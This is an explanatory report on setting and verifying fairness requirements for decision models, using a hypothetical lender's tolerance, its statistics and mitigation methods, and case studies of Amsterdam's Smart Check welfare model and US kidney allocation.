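Developers who receive only the original sentence may rely on their own idea of fairness. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 AI practitioners for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. One said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. A lender's model could be that accurate and still refuse every creditworthy person in a small group.

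### Building the tolerance into the model

The developers can treat the tolerance as a limit that the model must respect:

$$\min_h \; P(h(X)\neq Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert P(h(X){=}1 \mid Y{=}1, G{=}a) - P(h(X){=}1 \mid Y{=}1, G{=}b) \rvert \le \tau$$

Here h is the model, h(X) = 1 means it approves an applicant, and τ is the tolerance, which is 0.05 for this lender. The developers look for the model with the fewest wrong predictions among those whose gap is no larger than τ. This version treats refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one as equally serious, so a panel that disagrees should ask for different weights.

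Companies sometimes do the reverse. Three of the fairness specialists Smith interviewed described making the model as fair as they could without letting a business measure fall by more than a fixed amount. They set no limit on the gap. Suppose the lender allowed accuracy to fall by one point, but narrowing the gap to five points would lower it by two. The developers would stop with the gap still too large, and could truthfully say they had done all the company allowed. The panel should therefore ask which quantity the developers treated as the limit.

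Suppose a new version of the model approves 40 of the 50 creditworthy people in A but only 21 of the 30 in B. The approval rates are 80% and 70%, and the 10-point gap is twice the tolerance. The developers can try to close it by changing the data, the training or the approval thresholds.

**Reweighting the data** changes how much each past applicant counts during training. A common formula gives a person in group g with outcome y the weight

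$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(G{=}g)\,P(Y{=}y)}{P(G{=}g,\,Y{=}y)}$$

In the lender's data, each repayer gets a weight of 0.8 in group A and 1.33 in group B, while each non-repayer gets 1.2 in A and 0.86 in B. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 40%. Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare model. The method works with most software, but the formula has no setting for the tolerance, so the developers have to retrain the model and measure the resulting gap. Reweighting also tends to pull overall approval rates together, which a panel that chose equal opportunity didn't ask for. It is usually easier to defend legally than separate thresholds because every applicant faces the same rule, though the lender has still used group membership to create it.

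**Constraining the training** targets the chosen metric directly. Developers add a penalty for the gap between groups to the error the model is trained to minimise, and increase the penalty until the gap is small enough. But a gap of four points in the training data may be seven among new applicants, and a lender that bought its model may be unable to retrain it. The finished model can apply one rule to everyone without knowing their group, but it may have learned to favour a proxy for group membership, such as a postcode. An applicant who loses out could argue that the lender intended this.

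**Adjusting the thresholds** does not change the model. The lender lowers the score that people in B need until it approves 24 of the 30 who would repay. This works even if the lender bought the model, and it can meet the tolerance almost exactly on the test data. But the lender must know each new applicant's group, and separate thresholds expose it to claims of direct discrimination. The lender should first look for a single threshold at which the gap is acceptable.

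Whichever method they use, the developers need to know which group each past applicant belonged to. European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, although the AI Act makes a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems.

### How meaning gets lost

A system can meet its specification and still fail people if it predicts a poor stand-in for what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a tool that selected American patients for extra care, using predicted healthcare costs as a measure of need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from about 18% to 47%.

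The lender has a similar problem with the people it refuses. Credit agency records can show whether they repaid a loan from another lender, but not whether those who got no loan would have repaid one. The panel may have wanted to protect that second group.

Missing group labels can make a gap look smaller than it is. If few applicants fill in the voluntary form, the lender may guess their group from names and addresses. Suppose A and B have equal numbers of creditworthy applicants and the guesses put a random 10% of each group into the other. A true gap of six points would then appear as 4.8 points, and the lender would pass the check. Two of Smith's interviewees lacked demographic data and turned to measures of inequality across the whole platform. These measures can show that a few people get most of the benefits, but not whether people in B get less than people in A.

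Smaller groups, such as women in B, are harder to compare. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that a group of only a few people may provide no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity. The lender rejects 56% of all applicants, so it would reject every member of a group of five by chance about 5.5% of the time. Even that result would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level. For groups this small, the panel should read the files.

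Staff can also break an agreement even when the model's own decisions meet it. Suppose the model approves 80% of creditworthy people in both groups, but loan officers overturn 2% of those approvals in A and 10% in B. The final approval rates are 78.4% and 72%, a gap of 6.4 points. A test of the model alone would miss this gap, so the specification counts decisions after any change by staff.

Requirements sometimes change as they pass between teams. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2011 case study of large software projects in which requirements were narrowed, postponed or lost between product staff and engineers. Fairness toolkits don't prevent this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which many practitioners ran all the metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they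 picked to argue that a model was fair.

### Showing participants the decisions

Panel members can catch some of these errors by reviewing example decisions before launch. The lender could draw 60 past applications at random, remove the names, and show the panel what the finished system would have decided and why. If an error affects 5% of applications, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Three tables of eight members could split the files, with each table reading 20. The lender should also choose some cases to add, especially those close to the threshold and those whose outcome changed when the developers enforced the tolerance.

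Members should say whether each decision follows from what they agreed and, separately, whether they think it is right. A member with an irregular income might notice that the system treats three months without a payslip as three months without work. A review of 60 files is far too small to establish whether the gap is within five points.

Practical problems can change what people get to review. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The developers wanted recordings of real consultations but gave up because recording could damage trust and discourage lecturers from coming. They then staged some conversations, but these were too few and took too much work to clean up. In the end, 18 teaching experts answered questions from a simulated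 lecturer, producing more than 130 dialogues, and a language model judged how realistic the simulated lecturer's questions were. Each change was reasonable, but the experts ended up responding to an imitation of the people they normally help. Similarly, if a lender showed its panel invented applicants, the panel would not see the incomplete, confusing files in which errors are most likely.

Technical experts may also have to change a proposal before anyone can build it. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes a project in which participants created 14 designs, and experts from government and industry were asked at a later workshop what might work. The people who proposed an idea should see the changed version while they can still object.

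### How many people a test needs

A measured gap is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on how many people the lender tests. For two error rates, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a} + \frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}}$$

where p is a group's error rate and n is the number of people tested in it. If a model wrongly refuses about 10% of creditworthy people and the lender tests 200 from each group, the margin is 5.9 points. Even if the measured gap is zero, the true gap could plausibly be 5.9 points in either direction, so the lender can't verify a five-point tolerance. A margin of two points takes about 1,730 people per group. The lender could then verify the tolerance whenever the measured gap was below three points.

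Those 1,730 people must all be creditworthy, because the metric excludes everyone else. With base rates of 50% in A and 30% in B, the lender needs about 3,460 applicants from A and 5,770 from B. If B made up only 5% of applicants, the lender would need more than 115,000 applications in total. The lender's current model is even harder to check because it wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy people. It approved exactly 80% of them in both groups, but that result came from only 50 people in A and 30 in B, which gives a margin of 18 points.

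The choice of metric affects how many people are needed to check it. In an example using American income data, *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) needed about 1.6 times as many people to test equal opportunity as demographic parity. The paper also shows that equal samples from each group aren't always the most efficient, since the group whose results vary more needs more people.

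The agreement also has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Under Singh and colleagues' main test, a model counts as fair until the data show that its gap exceeds the tolerance. If the lender tests 200 people per group and measures a gap of seven points, the true gap could be between about 1 and 13 points. The test wouldn't prove a breach, so the lender could pass by collecting too little data. Singh and colleagues note that an organisation's internal auditors may prefer to reverse the test, so that the model fails unless the data show it is fair. The reversed test is better for a lender that claims to have kept an agreement.

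Their formula, adapted to the reversed test, gives the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of showing that B is not worse off by five points or more. With 10% error rates, the lender needs about 565 people per group if the true gap is zero, 1,570 if it is two points and 14,100 if it is four. A lender that can't test that many people can pool several years of data, aim for a smaller gap than the tolerance, or ask the panel for a tolerance that the lender can verify.

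Numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic, can also change a borderline result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared fairness tests of the same trained models under different settings. In one set of tests against a five-point margin, the settings changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included five points, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. However, compressing another model to 8-bit numbers changed a clear result. The original gap between the sexes was 3.9 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 4.6, but the compressed model no longer passed the test for being within five points. The lender should therefore test the version it will run.

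### The agreement record

Ten of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements. One said that everything happened through internal meetings. An agreement kept that way can disappear when a few people change jobs. The lender's record should contain:

- The full specification, with the version of the model and the software settings.
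- The options the panel rejected and why. For example, it rejected demographic parity because the lender could reach it within its limit on defaults only by refusing creditworthy people in A.
- The vote and the dissenters' reasons in their own words.
- The known trade-offs, such as approval rates of 50% in A and 38% in B, and the higher default rate among B's borrowers.
- The open questions, including how many refused applicants have no later loan and which groups are too small to test.

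Under SAF, the development team publishes indicators at launch, but readers also need this record to judge whether the indicators match the agreement. Public registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam, which Mushkani cites as precedents, describe the cities' algorithms and let people give feedback. An outside auditor can compare the record with the model. The assessment form in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a question about whether stakeholders' input reached the final decisions about the statistical model, which is hard to show with a list of workshops.

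### When to reopen the agreement

The mandate brings the panel back if a gap exceeds the tolerance or the lender changes the model. But it doesn't say what to do about an uncertain gap, or who can call the meeting if the lender would prefer not to. The record could add these rules:

| Trigger | Who can reopen the agreement | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval lies outside the tolerance | The panel's statistician | The lender fixes the system within 90 days or stops using it |
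| The interval still includes the tolerance after two yearly tests | The panel's statistician | The lender pays for more data, or the panel revises the objective |
| The lender plans to change the model, a threshold or the definition of repayment | The head of credit, who must give notice, or any employee who learns of an unannounced change | The lender tests the change before using it |
| Staff overturn approvals much more often in one group | Loan officers or the statistician | The panel reviews a sample of those cases |
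| Complaints reveal an unexpected harm | Any six panel members, or a debt charity with 20 documented cases | The panel meets within 60 days |
| The law changes | The panel's lawyer or the lender's | The panel gets new advice on every option |
| Two years pass | Nobody has to ask | The panel reviews the whole agreement |

An overly sensitive trigger would waste the panel's time. If a monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose choosing whether to fix the model, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, how certain it is, how many people the test covered and how much harm a mistake would do. In simulations, this reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the measured gap alone. That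 reduction depends on how one weighs a false alarm against a missed injustice, and applicants may weigh them differently from the lender. Collecting more data can also become a permanent excuse for not acting, so the table allows only two inconclusive tests.

### What development teams do with stakeholders' input

Product teams increasingly consult people outside the company, but usually too late to affect a fairness objective. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practice published up to August 2025. Since 2023, more of these studies have described companies involving users in testing and audits. Companies mostly do this after they have settled the main features, and often through user researchers or customer support. Practitioners said they had no structured way to bring users' views into work on responsible AI.

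AI teams often don't consult the people who bear the consequences of their systems. In the survey for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's management had imposed the objective.

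Boufaied and colleagues found something similar for fairness. Only 2 of their 26 interviewees described using stakeholders' or experts' definitions to turn concerns into requirements, while 10 started from problems they saw in the data. Ten consulted stakeholders when collecting requirements, but those stakeholders included supervisors, clients and colleagues. In such a study, a finance department's request to remove a feature counts as stakeholder input even if no borrower was consulted.

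Input also gets dropped after a team has collected it. Nearly half of the interviewees in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* said it was hard to get colleagues to act on what stakeholders had told them. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the damage to the company's reputation. The team may also lack the authority to make the final decision. Participants in *Making the Right Thing* (2025) said that board members or investors often overrode "final" decisions about which AI products to build. The lender's mandate partly guards against this by requiring the board's approval at the start.

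Some companies avoid consulting users. One of Smith's interviewees said that asking users about unreleased features was too great a public relations risk, even with confidentiality agreements. Another interviewee's team used test accounts to imitate people it couldn't reach, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, though the interviewee knew this was no substitute for recruiting real people.

In a better example from the study by Boufaied and colleagues, one team put fairness on the agenda of its regular planning meetings, broke down test results by gender, age and region, and tracked the fairness requirements in the same software as its other work. Deng and colleagues report that some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. The lender could likewise enter the panel's tolerance as a condition for launch, so that a developer would need a named manager's approval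 to ignore it.

Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees may exaggerate their own efforts or blame management for decisions they supported. The published record may also miss some of the cases in which stakeholders had the most influence, because people are less likely to publish evidence about systems that were never built (Ajmani et al., 2026, *To Build or Not to Build?*).

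## Two processes followed from start to finish: welfare checks in Amsterdam and kidney allocation in the United States

Two systems are unusually well documented. Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, consulted welfare recipients about it, tested it on real applicants, and then abandoned it. The American transplant system publicly debated for more than ten years who should get a donated kidney, adopted a new rule, and then began debating its replacement.

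### Smart Check, 2019 to 2024

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and may send it to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would do the initial review in place of the caseworker. Officials wanted it to send fewer people to the investigators and to be right more often about those it sent. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

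The team knew that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal that brought down the cabinet in 2021. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. The city also opened its records to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, whose joint account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

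| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | City staff present the plan to the Participation Council |
| March 2022 | The Participation Council advises the city to stop |
| May 2022 | The city tests the model and finds bias against migrants and men |
| March 2023 | Members of the elected city council learn of the project |
| Spring and summer 2023 | The model scores real applications in a pilot |
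| November 2023 | The alderman for social affairs stops the pilot |
| January 2024 | The city abolishes the Participation Council |
| April 2024 | The city council agrees to end the project |

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved, but the Participation Council did not. This standing body had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates, and could advise the city without being asked. City staff explained the model's purpose, data and variables to the council, along with an early analysis of bias, and two more meetings followed. Council member Anke van der Vliet told the reporters, "We distrusted it from the start."

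In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council said that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory and that the city was using people's data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered the approach disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

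Figures from the later pilot help to weigh that last point. The model flagged 408 of 1,582 applications. If 3% of the applicants, about 47 people, had committed fraud, the model would have flagged nearly eight others for each of them even if it had caught them all. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people with debts when the city reclaims the money. The council and the city partly disagreed about what counted as a useful result.

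The city removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it didn't stop the project. The council ended its involvement about six months after the first presentation, and the city then tested the model without the council.

### Who chose the metric, and why the other metrics disagreed

City officials chose the false positive share as the fairness metric and decided that it should be equal across groups. This share is the percentage of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. The officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear the same amount of that harm. None of the published accounts describes the Participation Council as taking part in this choice.

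Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
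| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and against Dutch applicants on the other. The base rates explain why. If p is the share of a group whose applications really did need investigation, then

$$\text{false positive share} = (1-p)\times\text{false positive rate}$$

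For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40%, so the base rate is about 60%. For Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 13.70 / 25.86, or about 53%, so the base rate is about 47%.

Of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, about 597 needed investigation. The model flagged 354 of them, along with 177 of the 403 who did not. Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, about 470 needed investigation, and the model flagged 209 of them, along with 137 of the other 530. Flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants (67% versus 60%), but non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigation were also more likely to be flagged (44% versus 26%). Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed over the same two measures in their dispute about COMPAS.

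The model could have met the city's metric and still treated the two groups unequally. With these base rates, even if the false positive share had been exactly 15% in both groups, the model would have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 28% of the Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant with a faultless application would have been about a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

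These base rates are also not reliable facts about migrants. More than half of the applications in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the data came from an unusual selection of cases. The city admitted that its staff applied the label subjectively. If they applied it more readily to non-Dutch applicants, the 60% base rate is too high and some of the model's flags that were counted as correct were mistakes.

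### Reweighting, and a pilot with two accounts

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than people without Dutch nationality.

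The team responded by reweighting the training data. Among applications that needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for the other applications. This nearly equalised the false positive share by nationality. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. A city spokesperson later said the bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the reweighted model could still discriminate against migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, and that the city would struggle to detect it.

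The gap in the false discovery rate grew as well. Reducing wrongful flags for one group can have this effect. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7% without losing any correct flags, only 28% of flagged non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged, compared with 40% of Dutch ones. That gap would have doubled from 6 points to 12, but the gap in how often the model flags each group would have shrunk from 18 points to 14. The impossibility theorems rule out equality on every metric but allow improvement on several, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

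In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on real applications. Its own account of the pilot differs from the reporters':

| | The city | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023 | June to August 2023 |
| Performance | Appeared better than the old method, with fewer false positives | More investigations, and hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Reversed, with more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals |

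The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* gives a third set of dates, April to July. Çapkurt (2025) supports the city's dates in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, an article that draws on the city's final evaluation. Çapkurt also agrees with the city that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Çapkurt is a law lecturer at Leiden and vice-chair of the Amsterdam commission that approved the project.

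The disagreement about performance may partly come from what each side counted. The model flagged 26% of applications, well above the 7% that caseworkers used to flag, which fits the reporters' account. But before any investigation, staff worked through a six-question checklist and could overrule the model, so there could be far fewer investigations than flags. Lighthouse Reports also points out that the city could have reduced the flags by raising the model's threshold, which it had set using data with far too many problem cases.

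Accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model, so it is unclear how well the two could be compared. According to the Pulitzer Center version, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model fully replaced the manual process, so there were no manual reviews from the same period to compare it with. If the second account is correct, the city's claim that the model did better rests on a comparison with earlier applications.

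The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% difference would mean wrong flags for 14.2% of women and 11.6% of men. The 95% margin of error on that 2.6-point gap would be 3.3 points, so chance alone could have produced it. The reporters described the gap they measured, and the city may have been correct that the pilot was too small to show what caused it. The reversal by nationality may be less likely to be due to chance, since Lighthouse Reports calls it substantial.

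In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. The alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped it later that month. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to the fall of 2024, but the city and the reporters' other accounts give November 2023.) Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months of testing. By the time the project ended, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

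The official reason was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. A tolerance sets that amount, and none of the accounts mentions one. Without a tolerance, officials had no agreed way to tell a failed pilot from one that needed more data. They also held the model to a standard the caseworkers had never met. Amsterdam went back to the manual process, although its own tests had shown that process to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

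### What the Participation Council's advice caused

The Participation Council's clearest effect was on the model's inputs. The city and the reporters both credit the council with getting age and other variables removed. That answered one of its objections but didn't make the model fair. The first test still found bias by gender and nationality, although none of the 15 remaining inputs recorded either.

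The advice did not stop the pilot, which began about a year later. It does not seem to have caused the cancellation either, though its influence there is harder to judge. The account on openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" and notes that the city council's concerns in the end reflected those of the Participation Council. But similar concerns are weak evidence of influence, because De Zwart had given the alderman much the same advice a few weeks before the decision, and after the childcare scandal any Dutch politician had reason to fear a biased welfare model. The alderman attributed the decision to the pilot's results and the criticism that would have followed. Welfare recipients had already put their objection on record, which may have made that criticism more threatening, but no published evidence shows this.

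The city might have saved most of the money it spent if it had followed the advice it received in 2022. But it would not have learned how its caseworkers performed, because they were tested after that advice was given. Van der Vliet was unimpressed by the discovery, saying the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

Applicants also had a small say, because the application form told them about Smart Check and let them refuse to have it process their data. Nobody refused, perhaps because some had no objection and others worried that refusing would look suspicious.

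Recipients' advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the constant demands for paperwork. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. No choice of metric for Smart Check could have met these requests.

In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and promises a new arrangement. It doesn't mention Smart Check. Until the new arrangement was in place, the city would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients. These are probably easier to replace than a council with its own legal basis.

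### Who should get a kidney

People, rather than a model trained on data, decided whom the American kidney score should favour. Its published rules award points for things such as years of waiting, and a computer uses them to rank candidates whenever a donor's kidney becomes available. But the score also uses predictive formulas, including one that estimates how long a kidney will work and another that estimates how long a candidate will live after a transplant.

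Congress created the national system in 1984. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules, and a nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing, ran the network during the redesign. For the book *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson, who co-founded the civil rights and technology group Upturn, studied how the rules changed, using about 1,500 pages of documents and roughly ten interviews. Robinson picked this case because two students had searched for an algorithm that people governed relatively well, so it was probably governed better than most.

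Public involvement in rationing kidney treatment goes back to Seattle in the early 1960s. A doctor there had invented a way to keep patients on dialysis for years but had only four machines. A committee of laypeople, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, read anonymous files and decided who would live. It had no clear rules, and reports that it favoured male breadwinners caused a public outcry. The committee closed, but in the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson traces the transplant system's practice of consulting the public to that committee.

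By 2003, kidneys were being wasted because those from young donors were going to old recipients who would not live long enough to use them fully, while young recipients got old kidneys and later needed another transplant. The first idea was to offer each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Many doctors liked this because it values a year of life equally, no matter who lives it.

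At public meetings, people objected that the rule would shut out many older patients. It would also hurt people who had received poor healthcare. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of worse access to care. Someone whose diabetes went untreated for years will probably gain fewer years from a transplant, so a rule that maximises life-years would penalise that person again.

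The next proposal, known as 20/80, was a compromise. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest would go to the 20% of candidates likely to live longest. The other 80% would go to people no more than 15 years older or younger than the donor.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the rule. A 40-year-old donor's kidney is of ordinary quality, and three candidates match it equally well:

| Candidate's age | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
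|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 4 | 9 |
| 65 | 7 | 4 |

A rule that maximises life-years gives the kidney to the 30-year-old. Under 20/80, the 65-year-old is too far in age from the donor, and the 50-year-old gets it if waiting time decides between the other two. If waiting time decides among all three, the 65-year-old gets it.

The federal government objected that 20/80 used age so directly that it would violate the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes with federal funding. Public comments supported the objection. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes one patient who had kept an inherited kidney disease in check for years through healthy habits, and who pointed out that favouring the young would penalise people for doing so.

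The final rule took effect on 4 December 2014, more than a decade after the debate began, as Data & Society's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild* notes. It still matched the longest-lasting fifth of kidneys with the candidates likely to live longest, but dropped the 15-year limit for the rest, where waiting time became the main factor. Robinson's interview and Le Clainche-Piel's review of the book in *Aux algorithmes, citoyens !* both describe longevity matching for the best kidneys, although Stanford HAI's summary has it the other way round. The legal objection mainly changed how the rule used age, which is still one of four facts in the formula that predicts how long a candidate will live, along with diabetes, time on dialysis and any previous transplant.

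### Who received transplants afterwards

The committee also had to decide how many points to give for a close match between the immune systems of donor and recipient. Close matches reduce the risk of rejection, but rewarding them made it harder for racial minorities to get a kidney. The designers adjusted these points several times. Le Clainche-Piel reports that later audits found Black and Hispanic patients' access to transplants had improved relative to white patients', but gives no figures. One plausible reason is that the new rule counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a hospital added the patient to the list much later. The improvement came after the rule took effect in 2014, but that doesn't show how much of it the rule caused, let alone how much public comment contributed.

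The redesign followed ten years of debate about the score but left another racial disparity in a number that went into it. Laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result, so many Black patients qualified for the waiting list later. OPTN eventually required hospitals to restore the lost waiting time. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, which covers a 2026 study, reports that transplants rose among Black candidates without falling among others, though its headline adds that transplant rates are declining.

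Geography also got little attention until 2017, when Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued. A lung that became available just across the river in New Jersey would have gone first to patients there, even if they were less ill. Waiting times for organs could differ by a factor of 20 between territories, and wealthy patients could join several lists and travel. The network later replaced the old territories with circles around each donor's hospital. Many transplant centres had preferred the old boundaries, so geography involved a conflict of interest that the long debate about young and old patients mostly did not address.

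### Continuous distribution

A patient just outside the circle may still lose a kidney to a less urgent patient just inside it. In December 2018, OPTN's board approved a framework for allocating all organs, called continuous distribution. It would replace hard boundaries with a single score that combines medical urgency, expected survival, biological compatibility, patient access and ease of delivery, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys & Pancreata Request for Feedback*. Someone then had to decide how much each factor should count.

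From January to March 2022, OPTN asked members of the transplant community to compare factors two at a time, presented as pairs of patient profiles. A method called the analytic hierarchy process turned their answers into weights. If someone considers urgency three times as important as waiting time, and waiting time twice as important as distance, the weights are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. OPTN's *Kidney Report on Public AHP Prioritization* (2022) lists 431 participants. Even if all of them had been patients, they would have been less than half a percent of the roughly 100,000 people waiting for an organ. The results were only advisory, since the kidney committee would decide which combinations of weights to simulate.

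*Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes software that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, which previously took more than six hours. The researchers simulated 50,000 policies, which would have taken one computer over 34 years at the old speed. They presented four that balance the objectives differently and built a website where committee members could explore the results. A committee can now see what a policy would probably do before defending it, but choosing among the four still requires the kind of value judgement people faced in 2008.

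The old arguments also returned, with one person commenting that the new system closely resembled the life-years model that the community had rejected (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, 2025). OPTN paused the kidney project in July 2025, and it was still on hold that November (OPTN, *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary*, 2025). So the 2014 score, as amended, was still used to rank candidates at the start of 2026.

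In a February 2026 letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that a decision affecting lung patients had gone forward the previous November without patient engagement or clear public communication, and against the unanimous opposition of OPTN's own lung committee. The letter gives only the patient groups' side, but it suggests that OPTN can still bypass its usual process, despite its long tradition of consultation.

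### Robinson's lessons and criticisms

Robinson admires the kidney process. Nobody got exactly what they wanted, but people could tolerate the compromise until they improved it. Robinson attributes this to four practices: the public took part, the designers explained the rule in plain language, analysts published forecasts of what each proposal would do, and an organisation separate from the one running the system audited the results.

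Robinson also came to expect less from public input than its supporters often promise. Public comment shaped opinion and helped people agree, but legal and political authorities set its limits. Reading the documents wasn't enough to prepare people to take part, because even Robinson found that a few minutes with an insider could change how the system looked. The experts who explain a rule therefore have power, because they choose what to simplify.

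Robinson's main criticism is that a careful process narrows people's attention. People debated who on the waiting list should get a kidney, but not who gets onto the list. Regulators can close a transplant centre whose patients do badly, so surgeons have a reason to turn away people who live far from the hospital or have nobody to look after them at home. Medicare, the federal health programme, paid for dialysis indefinitely but for only three years of the drugs that protect a transplant. Some poorer patients lost their new kidney and went back on the list. Congress extended the drug coverage starting in 2023, which may have done more for those patients than any change to the score could.

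Le Clainche-Piel finds gaps in Robinson's account. Participation was limited to a few representatives whom the institutions recognised, and Robinson says little about powerful professionals' interest in keeping control. Robinson also assumes that programmers wrote the agreed rule into the software unchanged and that hospitals followed it. An agreement can fail at either point, so the book is better evidence of how people settled on the rule than of how it was implemented.

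### The two processes compared

| | Smart Check | Kidney allocation to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The Participation Council advised and the city decided | The public commented and the network decided, within federal law |
| Time | Three meetings in about six months | More than ten years |
| Simulation | Main test two months after the council's advice | Published forecasts during the debate |
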